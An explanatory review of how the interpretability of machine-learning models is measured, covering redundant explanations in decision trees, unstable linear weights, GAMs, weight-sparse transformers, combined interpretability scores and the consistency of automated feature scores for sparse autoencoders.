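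Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that changing the order of the questions doesn't help. Whichever flag comes first, a yes determines the answer and a no leaves the same problem with one flag fewer. Any tree that gets every case right, even the smallest possible one, therefore has a path that goes through all n flags and ends in a yes.

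Another tree of the same size can avoid this problem. With three flags, the tree above has three questions and four endpoints, and two of its paths contain redundant conditions. In a second tree, the first question is whether the loan is for more than $10,000. For loans above that amount, the next question is whether the applicant owns a home. For other loans, it is whether the applicant has a steady job. In both cases, a yes to the second question means approval. This tree also has three questions and four endpoints, but none of its conditions is redundant. If the bank refuses someone who wants a large loan and doesn't own a home, it has to mention the size of the loan, because an applicant with a steady job but no home could still get a small one.

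Redundancy turns up in trees that people use as examples. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) describe a tiny tree that predicts from the weather whether someone will play tennis. One of its paths requires high humidity and an overcast sky, although the tree predicts a game on every overcast day. In the later paper, they list 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one has at least one redundant path. They don't say they chose these trees at random.

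Even algorithms that search for the best small tree produce redundant paths. One such tree, for tic-tac-toe, has a path with five conditions. Izza and colleagues fixed two of the five inputs at the values the path requires and tried all eight combinations of the other three. The prediction was the same every time, so three of the five conditions were unnecessary. *No silver bullet* (2023) uses the same tree to argue that most people would never find the shorter reason just by looking. That seems plausible, but the paper didn't test it on anyone.

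To find out how common the problem is, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. With software from the company Interpretable AI, limited to a depth of six, an average of 32% of a tree's paths were redundant. With an older program called ITI, the figure was 47%. For a dataset called "lending", 73% of the paths in the Interpretable AI tree were redundant, and these paths covered 80% of all possible inputs. (This doesn't mean 80% of real borrowers, since some combinations of inputs are much more common than others.)

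Size is a poor guide to how much redundancy a tree has. Three of the Interpretable AI trees had 63 nodes each, counting both questions and endpoints, and the shares of redundant paths were 9%, 28% and 37%. Those trees were for different datasets, but Izza and colleagues also report on pairs of trees with the same number of nodes for the same data. BinOCT and OSDT are both programs that search for optimal trees:

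| Dataset | Program | Nodes | Accuracy | Redundant paths | Possible inputs covered by them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| monk1 | BinOCT | 13 | 91% | 2 of 7 | 11% |
| monk1 | OSDT | 13 | 100% | 4 of 7 | 41% |
| tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 15 | 77% | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 15 | 83% | 6 of 8 | 37% |

Neither program is consistently better. OSDT's tree for monk1 has more redundant paths, but two thirds of the inputs on each of BinOCT's redundant paths are unnecessary, compared with one third on each of OSDT's. The trees in each pair also differ in accuracy, so these aren't perfect comparisons.

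Deep trees can contain far more redundancy. In one ITI tree for thyroid data, a path of length 40 reduces to a reason with five or six inputs. Some of that reduction probably comes from merging repeated questions about the same input, which are common in ITI's trees. *No silver bullet* describes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which at least ten of the 19 conditions on one of the longest paths are redundant.

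The same thing happens with rule lists. Take the rule list that refuses anyone with a payment over 90 days late, then approves anyone with low debt, and refuses everyone else. If an applicant has high debt and has always paid on time, a clerk reading down the list might say the bank refused him because he had no late payments and high debt. But his high debt is enough to explain the refusal, since a payment over 90 days late would also have led to one. *No silver bullet* measured redundancy in rule lists built by the CN2 algorithm. On the worst dataset, about 50% of the conditions in an average explanation were redundant, compared with about 60% for Interpretable AI's trees.

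Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having succinct explanations, "decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable". This conclusion depends on that definition. A path with redundant conditions is still a correct explanation, and the redundancy doesn't make the tree less simulatable, because a clerk who runs it by hand has to check those conditions anyway. It matters more to the applicant who gets the letter.

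A computer can also remove it quickly, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees. A bank that does this gets shorter letters from the same tree, but its staff then depend on a second program to explain a model they were supposed to be able to read themselves.

### Short reasons without a shallow tree

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines a model as interpretable if each of its decisions has a sufficient reason with at most k inputs, where k is small enough for people to cope with. A decision tree at most k questions deep always qualifies, because no path has more than k conditions.

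Deeper trees can qualify too. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job and low debt, and also anyone who has a guarantor and collateral. Two inputs are enough to explain any approval. Two are also enough for any refusal, because a refused applicant must lack something from each pair, such as low debt and a guarantor. So k is 2, but any decision tree that represents this policy needs at least four levels of questions. Someone who judged the tree by its depth would expect its explanations to be twice as long as they need to be.

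The red-flag policy has the opposite problem. The bank can explain most refusals by naming one flag, but it can explain an approval only by saying that all n flags are absent. With ten flags, k is 10, and drawing the tree differently will not reduce it.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that if every decision has a reason that uses at most k inputs, a list of 2kᵏ reasons is enough to cover every possible case, however many inputs the model has. For k = 3, that is 2 × 3³ = 54 reasons, which a bank could print on a couple of pages.

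The policy with the two pairs is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins groups of conditions with "or". Cooper and colleagues designed a new class of these formulas, nested k-DNFs, in which every decision has a reason with at most k inputs. They compared them with CART trees of depth k on 11 datasets, and neither was consistently more accurate. On tic-tac-toe with k = 5, the trees reached 91% accuracy and the formulas at most 78%. On the medical dataset Lymph with k = 3, the trees reached 80% and the better of two versions of the formulas reached 87%.

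This definition can rate a single model, and the rating doesn't depend on how the model is drawn. But it treats a reason with three obscure inputs as equal to one with three familiar inputs, and it assumes that people want the shortest explanation.

### When people prefer a longer rule

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) studied the plausibility of rules, meaning how willing people are to accept a rule as an explanation. They collected about 3,000 judgments from people recruited online and found no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones.

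One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to think that a detailed description is more likely to be true than one part of it. "She missed a payment" must be at least as likely as "she missed a payment, uses most of her credit limit and has opened three new accounts this year". But the longer version sounds more like someone in financial trouble, so an applicant might find it more convincing, even if the missed payment alone decided the application.

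If so, removing redundant conditions could make a bank's letters more precise but less persuasive. Persuasiveness isn't a good reason to keep those conditions, because a rule that people readily accept may not help them predict the model or change its decision. The result is also consistent with Piltaver and colleagues, whose respondents preferred trees with fewer endpoints. Those respondents were rating whole trees, and someone can want a small tree and still like a detailed reason for one decision.

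### Weights that tell opposite stories

Two linear models can have the same inputs and make almost the same predictions, but disagree about whether an input is good or bad. Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's debt according to one credit bureau and x₂ is the same debt according to another, both in thousands of dollars. The two figures are nearly always almost equal. Consider these two formulas for risk:

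- Model A: x₁ + x₂
- Model B: 5x₁ − 3x₂

If both bureaus report a debt of 3, both models give a score of 6. If the second bureau reports 3.01, model A gives 6.01 and model B gives 5.97. The difference between their scores is always 4(x₁ − x₂), so it stays small as long as the bureaus agree. Any other pair of weights that adds to 2 would do about as well on these applicants, including 100 and −98.

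The weight on x₂ has opposite signs in the two models. Another $1,000 of debt in the second bureau's records adds a point of risk in model A but subtracts three points in model B. A loan officer who read model B's weights might conclude that debt reported by the second bureau is a good sign. Both models do well on simulatability, since a clerk can calculate either formula in seconds. Both inputs also have clear names, so at least the inputs pass the test of decomposability.

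A test on ordinary applicants would hardly distinguish the models, but a test on an unusual applicant would. If the second bureau mistakenly reports a debt of 5 instead of 3, model A's score rises to 8 and model B's falls to 0.

The bank's weights may depend on small accidents in the data. In ordinary linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²). For a correlation of 0.99, that is about 50, so the typical error in each weight is about seven times as large as for uncorrelated inputs. Regularisation can reduce this variation. A penalty on squared weights would be 1² + 1² = 2 for model A and 5² + 3² = 34 for model B, so training would produce something close to model A. But this happens because A's weights are small, so it isn't evidence that both bureaus' figures matter equally.

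Changing the list of inputs can also reverse a weight, as in Lipton's example of flu vaccination. Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose there are as many people over 65 as under, that 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group are vaccinated, and that their risks of flu are as follows:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 10% | 20% |
| Under 65 | 2% | 4% |
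| Everyone | 8.4% | 7.2% |

Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But most vaccinated people are old, so their overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, higher than for unvaccinated people. A linear model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, and adding age would make the weight negative. Both weights describe real associations, but a patient who reads the first model could draw the dangerous conclusion that vaccination raises risk.

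When the true relationship is curved, a linear model can also give weight to an input that has no effect, as in the mortality test in *Explainable AI for Trees*. For example, the risk of death might be high for people who are very thin or very heavy and low for those in between. A straight line can't follow that shape. If people at both extremes also see their doctors more often, the model can predict better by giving weight to the number of visits, and someone reading its weights could then conclude that seeing a doctor is dangerous. Another linear model with the same number of inputs could avoid this if one input were the distance from a healthy body weight.

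### The training algorithm and the sample

GAMs can follow curves, but the shape of each curve depends on the algorithm that fits it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared a range of training algorithms on real and simulated data, and found that different algorithms can produce different and even contradictory GAMs from the same data, although the models are equally accurate.

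Suppose that some applicants leave out their income and the bank's software fills in the average, $40,000. If people who hide their income default more often, the data contain a sudden jump in risk at exactly $40,000. An algorithm that builds curves out of small decision trees can reproduce the jump, and an analyst who sees it will probably wonder what is special about that number. An algorithm that fits smooth curves will spread the jump over nearby incomes or lose it altogether. Both models have one curve per input, but only the first reveals the problem with the data. (A jagged curve can also be noise, so the analyst would still have to investigate.)

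Chang and colleagues also found that GAMs which use only a few inputs can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups. Suppose that an input matters only for 1% of applicants, and that including it cuts their error rate from 40% to 10%. The overall error rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. An algorithm designed to keep the model small may well leave the input out, and those applicants will then get four times as many wrong decisions. Chang and colleagues considered GAMs built from trees the most trustworthy overall, because these offered the best balance between accuracy, sparsity and faithfulness to the data.

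The same algorithm can also produce different models from different samples of the same population. Guidotti and Ruggieri's *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* found that trees were less stable than linear models. This is partly because most tree algorithms choose questions one at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. Suppose the best first question about credit use sorts 702 of 1,000 past applicants correctly, and the best one about late payments sorts 700. If the bank replaces a few of those applicants and retrains the tree, the question about late payments could easily become the better one. It would divide people into different groups, so the questions below it would probably change too.

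The bank could then have two trees with the same number of questions and nearly the same accuracy. Before the retraining, it might send people letters saying that they use too much of their credit limit. A month later, its letters to people in the same position might cite late payments instead. A loan officer who had learned the old tree would have to learn the new one from scratch, and no measure of the new tree alone would show this.

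### Neural networks with few connections

Networks of one class can differ in interpretability even when they predict equally well. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each component interacts with many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

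To compare the sparse models with dense ones, they used simple tasks with a clear right answer. One task was to end a quoted piece of text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well. The part that remained is the circuit for that task. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

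The circuit for quotation marks is small enough for people to follow from start to finish. One neuron responds to both single and double quotation marks, and another distinguishes between them. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. In a dense model, the connections that do the same job are so tangled that people could hardly follow them.

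The comparison matches the networks on performance but not on size, so it isn't exactly like comparing two trees with the same number of nodes. The size of a circuit is only a proxy for how well people understand it, and understanding how a network closes quotation marks does little to explain the rest of its behavior.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and large language models have billions of weights.

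## How can the interpretability of a single model be measured?

Goel and Weber (2025), in *Measuring Interpretability*, reviewed approaches to quantifying how interpretable a trained model is. They found that all of these approaches measure interpretability only indirectly, by quantifying something associated with it, and that researchers haven't agreed on an objective measure. A longer version of the review, Goel and Weber (2026), comes to the same conclusion. *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of the literature on explaining opaque models, found no standard protocol and no consensus on metrics there either.

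Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, divide measures of interpretability into heuristics and user-based measures. A heuristic is a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a model. Heuristics are easy to define but are of little use for comparing models of different types, because a node in a decision tree differs from a node in a neural network. For a user-based measure, researchers ask people whether they understand a model, or which of two models they understand better. People can compare a tree with a network, but their answers are hard to turn into a number and may depend on how the model is drawn.

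Bibal and Frénay complained that researchers who used heuristics didn't check them with users, and that those who surveyed users didn't try to derive heuristics from the answers. Researchers have since proposed several measures meant to connect the two approaches.

Researchers sometimes check a measure against common beliefs instead. In a separate conference paper, Goel and Weber (2025) validate interpretability using the beliefs that deep learning is less interpretable than decision trees and that a model gets less interpretable as its number of inputs grows. This is a reasonable first check, but it is partly circular. Bibal and Frénay suggest that a very simple support vector machine, a type of model usually treated as a black box, may be more interpretable than a very complex tree. If a measure gave that result, we couldn't use the common belief to decide whether the measure was wrong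 or had found a real exception.

### Counting within a class

The simplest measures count the parts of a model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for training interpretable models on 216 real datasets. They used sparsity as a proxy for the interpretability of linear models, and size for trees.

They don't compare a linear model's count with a tree's, because they think nobody can compare interpretability across such different classes consistently and objectively. They compare the methods mainly by accuracy instead. Their overview of the methods lists simulatability as the main interpretability property of decision trees and decomposability as that of linear models, so the two counts may not even be proxies for the same property.

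Counting a model's parts, such as the nodes in a tree, is easy and often useful for comparing models of the same class. If a bank has two trees for the same loan decision, it can reasonably expect the one with 15 nodes to be easier to read than the one with 150. But the count leaves out most of the properties that make models of the same size differ in interpretability, such as redundant conditions in a tree or opposite signs on a linear model's weights, and it doesn't reflect what the inputs mean.

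A low count doesn't guarantee that people will accept the model either. Bibal and Frénay cite a report that doctors may refuse a simple, readable tree because they doubt that something so simple can represent a complex medical situation. Bibal and Frénay call this a problem of usability rather than interpretability. Small models can also be slow to find. Billa and colleagues report that the methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

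### One count for all classes

Decision complexity is an attempt to compare models of any class. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the minimum number of parameters that a trained model needs to make a prediction for a new case. It is the number of nodes in a tree, inputs in a linear model or connections in a neural network. For a random forest, it is the total number of nodes in all the trees. For the nearest-neighbours method, which compares a new case with every training case and predicts from the most similar ones, it is the number of training cases.

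Jo and colleagues calculated decision complexity for models trained on three datasets, about reoffending (COMPAS), income (Adult) and credit (German). They also rated the simulatability of each type of model themselves:

| Model | COMPAS | Adult | German | Their simulatability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, three questions deep | 15 | 15 | 15 | High |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-high |
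| Tree grown by CART | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
| Nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-low |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

The scores and the ratings often disagree. The neural network has lower decision complexity than the CART tree on two of the three datasets, although the researchers rate such trees as easier to simulate. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on a user test, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

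Some of it comes from the rule for trees, which doesn't fit the definition very well. A tree uses only one path to make a prediction. In the full tree, that path has three questions and an endpoint, or four of the 15 nodes. The average CART tree for COMPAS has about 389 questions and 390 endpoints, and if it were evenly balanced, a path would contain about nine questions. Under a literal reading of the definition, this tree would therefore score about 10. The network would still score 700, because it uses every connection for every prediction.

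Decision complexity also counts a question, a multiplication and a comparison with a past case as equally difficult. This seems to understate the interpretability of nearest neighbours in particular. Comparing an applicant with 4,629 others by hand would be impractical, but the explanation "four of the five most similar applicants defaulted" is easy to follow.

### A tree and a linear model

People who agree to measure a model's interpretability by counting must still decide what to count. Suppose a bank has trained two models for the same loan decision, a full binary tree of depth 9 and a linear model with 20 inputs.

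| | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,023 nodes (511 questions and 512 endpoints) | 21 parameters (20 weights and a constant) |
| Work per prediction | 9 comparisons | 20 multiplications |

The tree is almost 50 times as large as the linear model, but it takes about half as much work per prediction, or less if the clerk's 20 additions also count.

These two results matter to different people. If each comparison or multiplication takes ten seconds, a clerk needs 90 seconds to decide on an application with the tree, and 200 seconds plus the time for the additions with the linear model. An auditor who has to read the whole model, at ten seconds per question or parameter, needs about 85 minutes for the tree and three and a half minutes for the linear model.

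Neither count is much help to an adviser who wants to know how another $1,000 of debt would change the model's prediction for an applicant. In the linear model, a single weight gives the effect on the score, and that effect is the same for every applicant. In the tree, the effect depends on the applicant's other answers and on whether the extra debt crosses one of the tree's thresholds.

The bank could combine the two counts by giving the better model a score of 1 on each and scaling the other. The linear model then scores 1 for size and 9/20 = 0.45 for work, while the tree scores 21/1,023 = 0.02 for size and 1 for work. If w is the weight on work and 1 − w the weight on size, the totals are

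linear model: 1 − 0.55w, tree: 0.02 + 0.98w

The linear model ranks higher than the tree if w is below about 0.64 and lower if w is above that. Someone has to choose w, and nothing in either model indicates what it should be.

### Combined scores

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, propose a weighted score of this kind for algorithms that produce trees or rules. It has three components:

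- **Predictivity** is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the most common outcome. If the baseline is wrong for 30% of applicants and the model for 18%, predictivity is 1 − 18/30 = 0.4.
- **Stability** compares the rules that an algorithm produces from two separate samples. It is twice the number of rules they share, divided by the total number of rules in both sets. If the sets contain four and six rules and have three in common, stability is 6/10 = 0.6.
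- **Simplicity** depends on the total length of the rules, where a rule's length is its number of conditions. It is the smallest total among the algorithms in the comparison divided by this algorithm's total.

Two samples almost never produce exactly the same threshold for an input like income. Margot and Luta therefore sort thresholds into bins before comparing rules, so "income above $40,100" and "income above $40,300" can count as the same condition.

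They tested five algorithms on six datasets where the task was to predict a number. With equal weights, SIRUS, an algorithm designed to be stable, had the highest score on all six. Margot and Luta say that analysts should choose weights to suit their goals, and their published components make it possible to calculate what other weights would do. These are the results for Machine, a dataset about computer performance:

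| Algorithm | Equal weights | Half on predictivity | Half on stability | Half on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| RuleFit | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.56 | **0.60** | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 | **0.64** |
| SIRUS | **0.57** | 0.54 | **0.68** | 0.49 |

The other two components get a quarter of the weight each in the last three columns. On Machine, SIRUS drops from first to narrowly last when predictivity gets half of the weight. The ranking on this dataset changes easily because the top three scores are so close with equal weights. On Abalone, a dataset for estimating the age of shellfish, SIRUS leads with all four sets of weights. A combined score is more convincing if the analyst also reports a check like this.

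This score also oddly counts accuracy as part of interpretability, so people who are willing to give up some accuracy for an interpretable model can't use it to decide how much to give up.

Because simplicity is relative, adding a third algorithm can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose algorithm A scores 0.5 for both predictivity and stability and its rules have 20 conditions in total, while algorithm B scores 0.7 for both and has 40 conditions. With equal weights, A wins by (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67 to (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63. Adding an algorithm with only ten conditions, even one that is useless for prediction, lowers A's simplicity from 1 to 0.5 and B's from 0.5 to 0.25, so B wins by 0.55 to 0.50.

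Margot and Luta acknowledge that the score is meaningful only in a comparison. They suggest asking people how large a rule set they would accept and using the answer as a fixed reference point. They also concede that the score treats 100 rules with one condition each and one rule with 100 conditions as equally simple, which is debatable.

Stability is a property of the training algorithm, so a bank that already has a model can't calculate it from that model alone. The bank would have to train at least one more model on other data, and the result wouldn't measure how well its loan officers can understand the current one.

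### Timing a model as a program

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the interpretability of models by running them. The models are policies, which choose actions in a game or control task. The researchers trained roughly 40,000 smaller policies to imitate large neural networks. The smaller policies were linear models, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of inputs) and small neural networks.

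They then "unfolded" every policy, translating it into plain Python code that carries out one operation at a time. The time the computer takes to choose an action stands for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy. These two measures correspond to the two versions of Lipton's simulatability, and to the two rows of the table for the tree and the linear model.

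One of their examples is a linear policy for a task called MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. It calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v and takes the action with the highest one:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60 when the car is moving right with v = 0.02, so the policy pushes right. When the car is moving left with v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. Around this position, the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is a sensible way to gain speed.

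A person can discover this with a pencil in a few minutes, and it is probably the most useful thing to know about the policy, but neither measure depends on it. Replacing the weights with random numbers of the same length would change neither the program's running time nor its size in bytes.

The measures distinguished between policies of the same class only after unfolding. Without it, these policies had almost the same time and size even when their numbers of parameters were very different. Trees were faster than neural networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters, so no class was best on both measures. The best compromise between performance and either measure also varied by task. It was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong.

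Kohler and colleagues say that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They recruited no participants and rely on published studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models with equations. Their results for time agree with those studies but their results for size don't, and for size they cite Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree. Since they could find support for either outcome, the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. A better test would give people some of the 40,000 policies and check whether they make more mistakes with the slower ones.

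Run time has some indirect support as a measure, because the people who ran small models by hand also took longer when a model needed more operations. But operations that take a computer the same time can differ in difficulty for a person. A processor multiplies 0.969 by −0.5 about as fast as it checks which of the two is larger, while most people would find the comparison much easier. The time on a computer therefore probably understates the advantage of trees for someone working by hand.

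### Learning a measure from people

Researchers can also use people's answers to construct the measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which 334 respondents calculated the results of mathematical formulas for certain inputs and worked out how the result would behave if one part of the formula varied. The researchers then fitted a linear model that uses a formula's structure to predict how well people do with it, including the number of operations and how many of them, such as logarithms, go beyond ordinary arithmetic.

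This heuristic is derived from what users can do, the kind of connection Bibal and Frénay had found missing. When the researchers used it to search for new formulas, the results were at least as accurate as those from a search for short formulas, at the same level of compromise between accuracy and interpretability. *Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor, 2022) takes a related approach with a "cognitive complexity score" based on human learning, intended partly for managers choosing between algorithms.

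A measure of interpretability fitted to 334 people describes a typical user. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that learns a separate measure for each user. The system searches for formulas that fit a dataset and, during the search, shows the user two formulas at a time and asks which is more interpretable. It learns the user's measure from the answers and uses it to guide the rest of the search.

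The measure is a small neural network that sees six properties of a formula. For (ln|x₁₂| + x₄) × x₄, one of the formulas in the paper, they are:

- total size: 6 (three variables and three operations)
- operations: 3
- operations beyond arithmetic: 1 (the logarithm)
- longest chain of such operations inside one another: 1
- constants: 0
- different variables: 2

The network turns these six numbers into a score. Suppose it gives one formula 0.2 and another 0.5, but the user prefers the first. The training error is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the first score relative to the second. The user never has to define interpretability or rate a formula.

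To save the user's time, the system first trains the network on scores from the general measure of 2020, then queries the user about the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. It scores each formula ten times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and treats a large spread in the scores as a sign of uncertainty.

Virgolin and colleagues tried this with 61 participants and two real datasets. The personal measures could differ greatly between people, and participants tended to prefer the formulas from their own search to those found with one measure shared by everyone. This is good evidence that a single ranking of models won't suit all users, even when all the models belong to the same class.

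The system learns a preference, though. Its participants only said which formula they found more interpretable, whereas the 2020 survey tested whether people could work with a formula. In other experiments, the models that people liked or felt confident about weren't always those that helped them most. The screen also displayed the size of each formula, which may have encouraged some participants to choose the one with the smaller number.

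The measure reflects a person's preferences only about a formula's structure. None of the six properties depends on what the variables mean, so a formula with "debt" and "income" gets the same score as one with V12 and V87. A loan officer who consistently chose formulas with familiar inputs couldn't train the system to favor them. As Virgolin and colleagues point out, the approach would also work for decision trees, but the properties would have to be different. Comparing a tree with a formula would require properties that make sense for both.

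Forward simulation can replace a learned measure for one user and one model, and it would partly check Barbiero and colleagues' inference equivariance. But it takes the user much longer than clicking on a formula, and the result applies only to that user and model.

### Automated scores for neural networks

None of these methods helps much with a large language model, which has far too many parameters for a count to be informative. Researchers usually measure the interpretability of its parts instead. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses the language model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. For example, one feature might be active when the text is about contracts.

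A model can have millions of features, so researchers automate the scoring as well. A language model is given passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "legal language about contracts". A second language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores are consistent. They compared four:

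- **Simulation** measures how well the second model predicts the strength of the feature's response to each word or part of a word.
- **Detection** measures how well it can tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.
- **Fuzzing** is similar, but concerns marked words within a passage.
- **Purity** measures whether the feature responds strongly only to the concept in the explanation.

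The experiments used two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and changed one step of the procedure at a time: the collection of texts, the random selection of example passages, the model that writes the explanation, or the wording of the explanation.

They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance, including the variance of the same feature's score from one run to the next. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance between runs is 0.01, the result is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75, which they count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

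| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random selection of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

(Estimates can fall slightly below zero when there is no consistency.) Rewording an explanation makes little difference to most of the scores. But when the researchers drew another random set of passages from the same texts, a feature's first score barely predicted its next one. Lists of the ten best features overlapped about as much as random lists, except with fuzzing. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average.

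The case is less clear-cut for different collections of texts, because some of the variation in scores could be genuine. A feature for legal language, for example, may be easier to explain from contracts than from computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is much less plausible.

They also compared three autoencoder designs, because researchers use these scores to argue that one design is more interpretable than another. For all four scores in both language models, procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did. For simulation in Pythia-160M, the random selection of passages alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection in Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

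van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers who use one collection of texts and one random selection can't reliably attribute a difference in scores to the design. For comparisons of average scores, this is a little too strong. Random variation largely cancels out in an average, and if the errors are independent, an average over 250 features is about 16 times as precise as a single score. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the texts. The average simulation score for Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection, so two papers that used different texts could report a gap of that size for the same autoencoder.

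Comparing two designs within one study avoids that problem, but the result still depends on which score is used. In Pythia-160M, two of the designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in their simulation scores and by almost nothing in their fuzzing scores.

The study compares autoencoders for the same language model. Comparing two language models would presumably be harder, because each would need its own autoencoder and the features wouldn't match.

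van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random selections of passages before drawing any conclusions. If the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as random lists would, researchers should treat the scores with caution. They also ask researchers to report the texts, the number of example passages and how they selected them, the number of random selections, the model that wrote the explanations and at least one measure of stability. A score that passes these checks is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong about what people understand. The experiments didn't test that, and they used the same language model for all the scoring, so the choice of that model may be a further source of variation.
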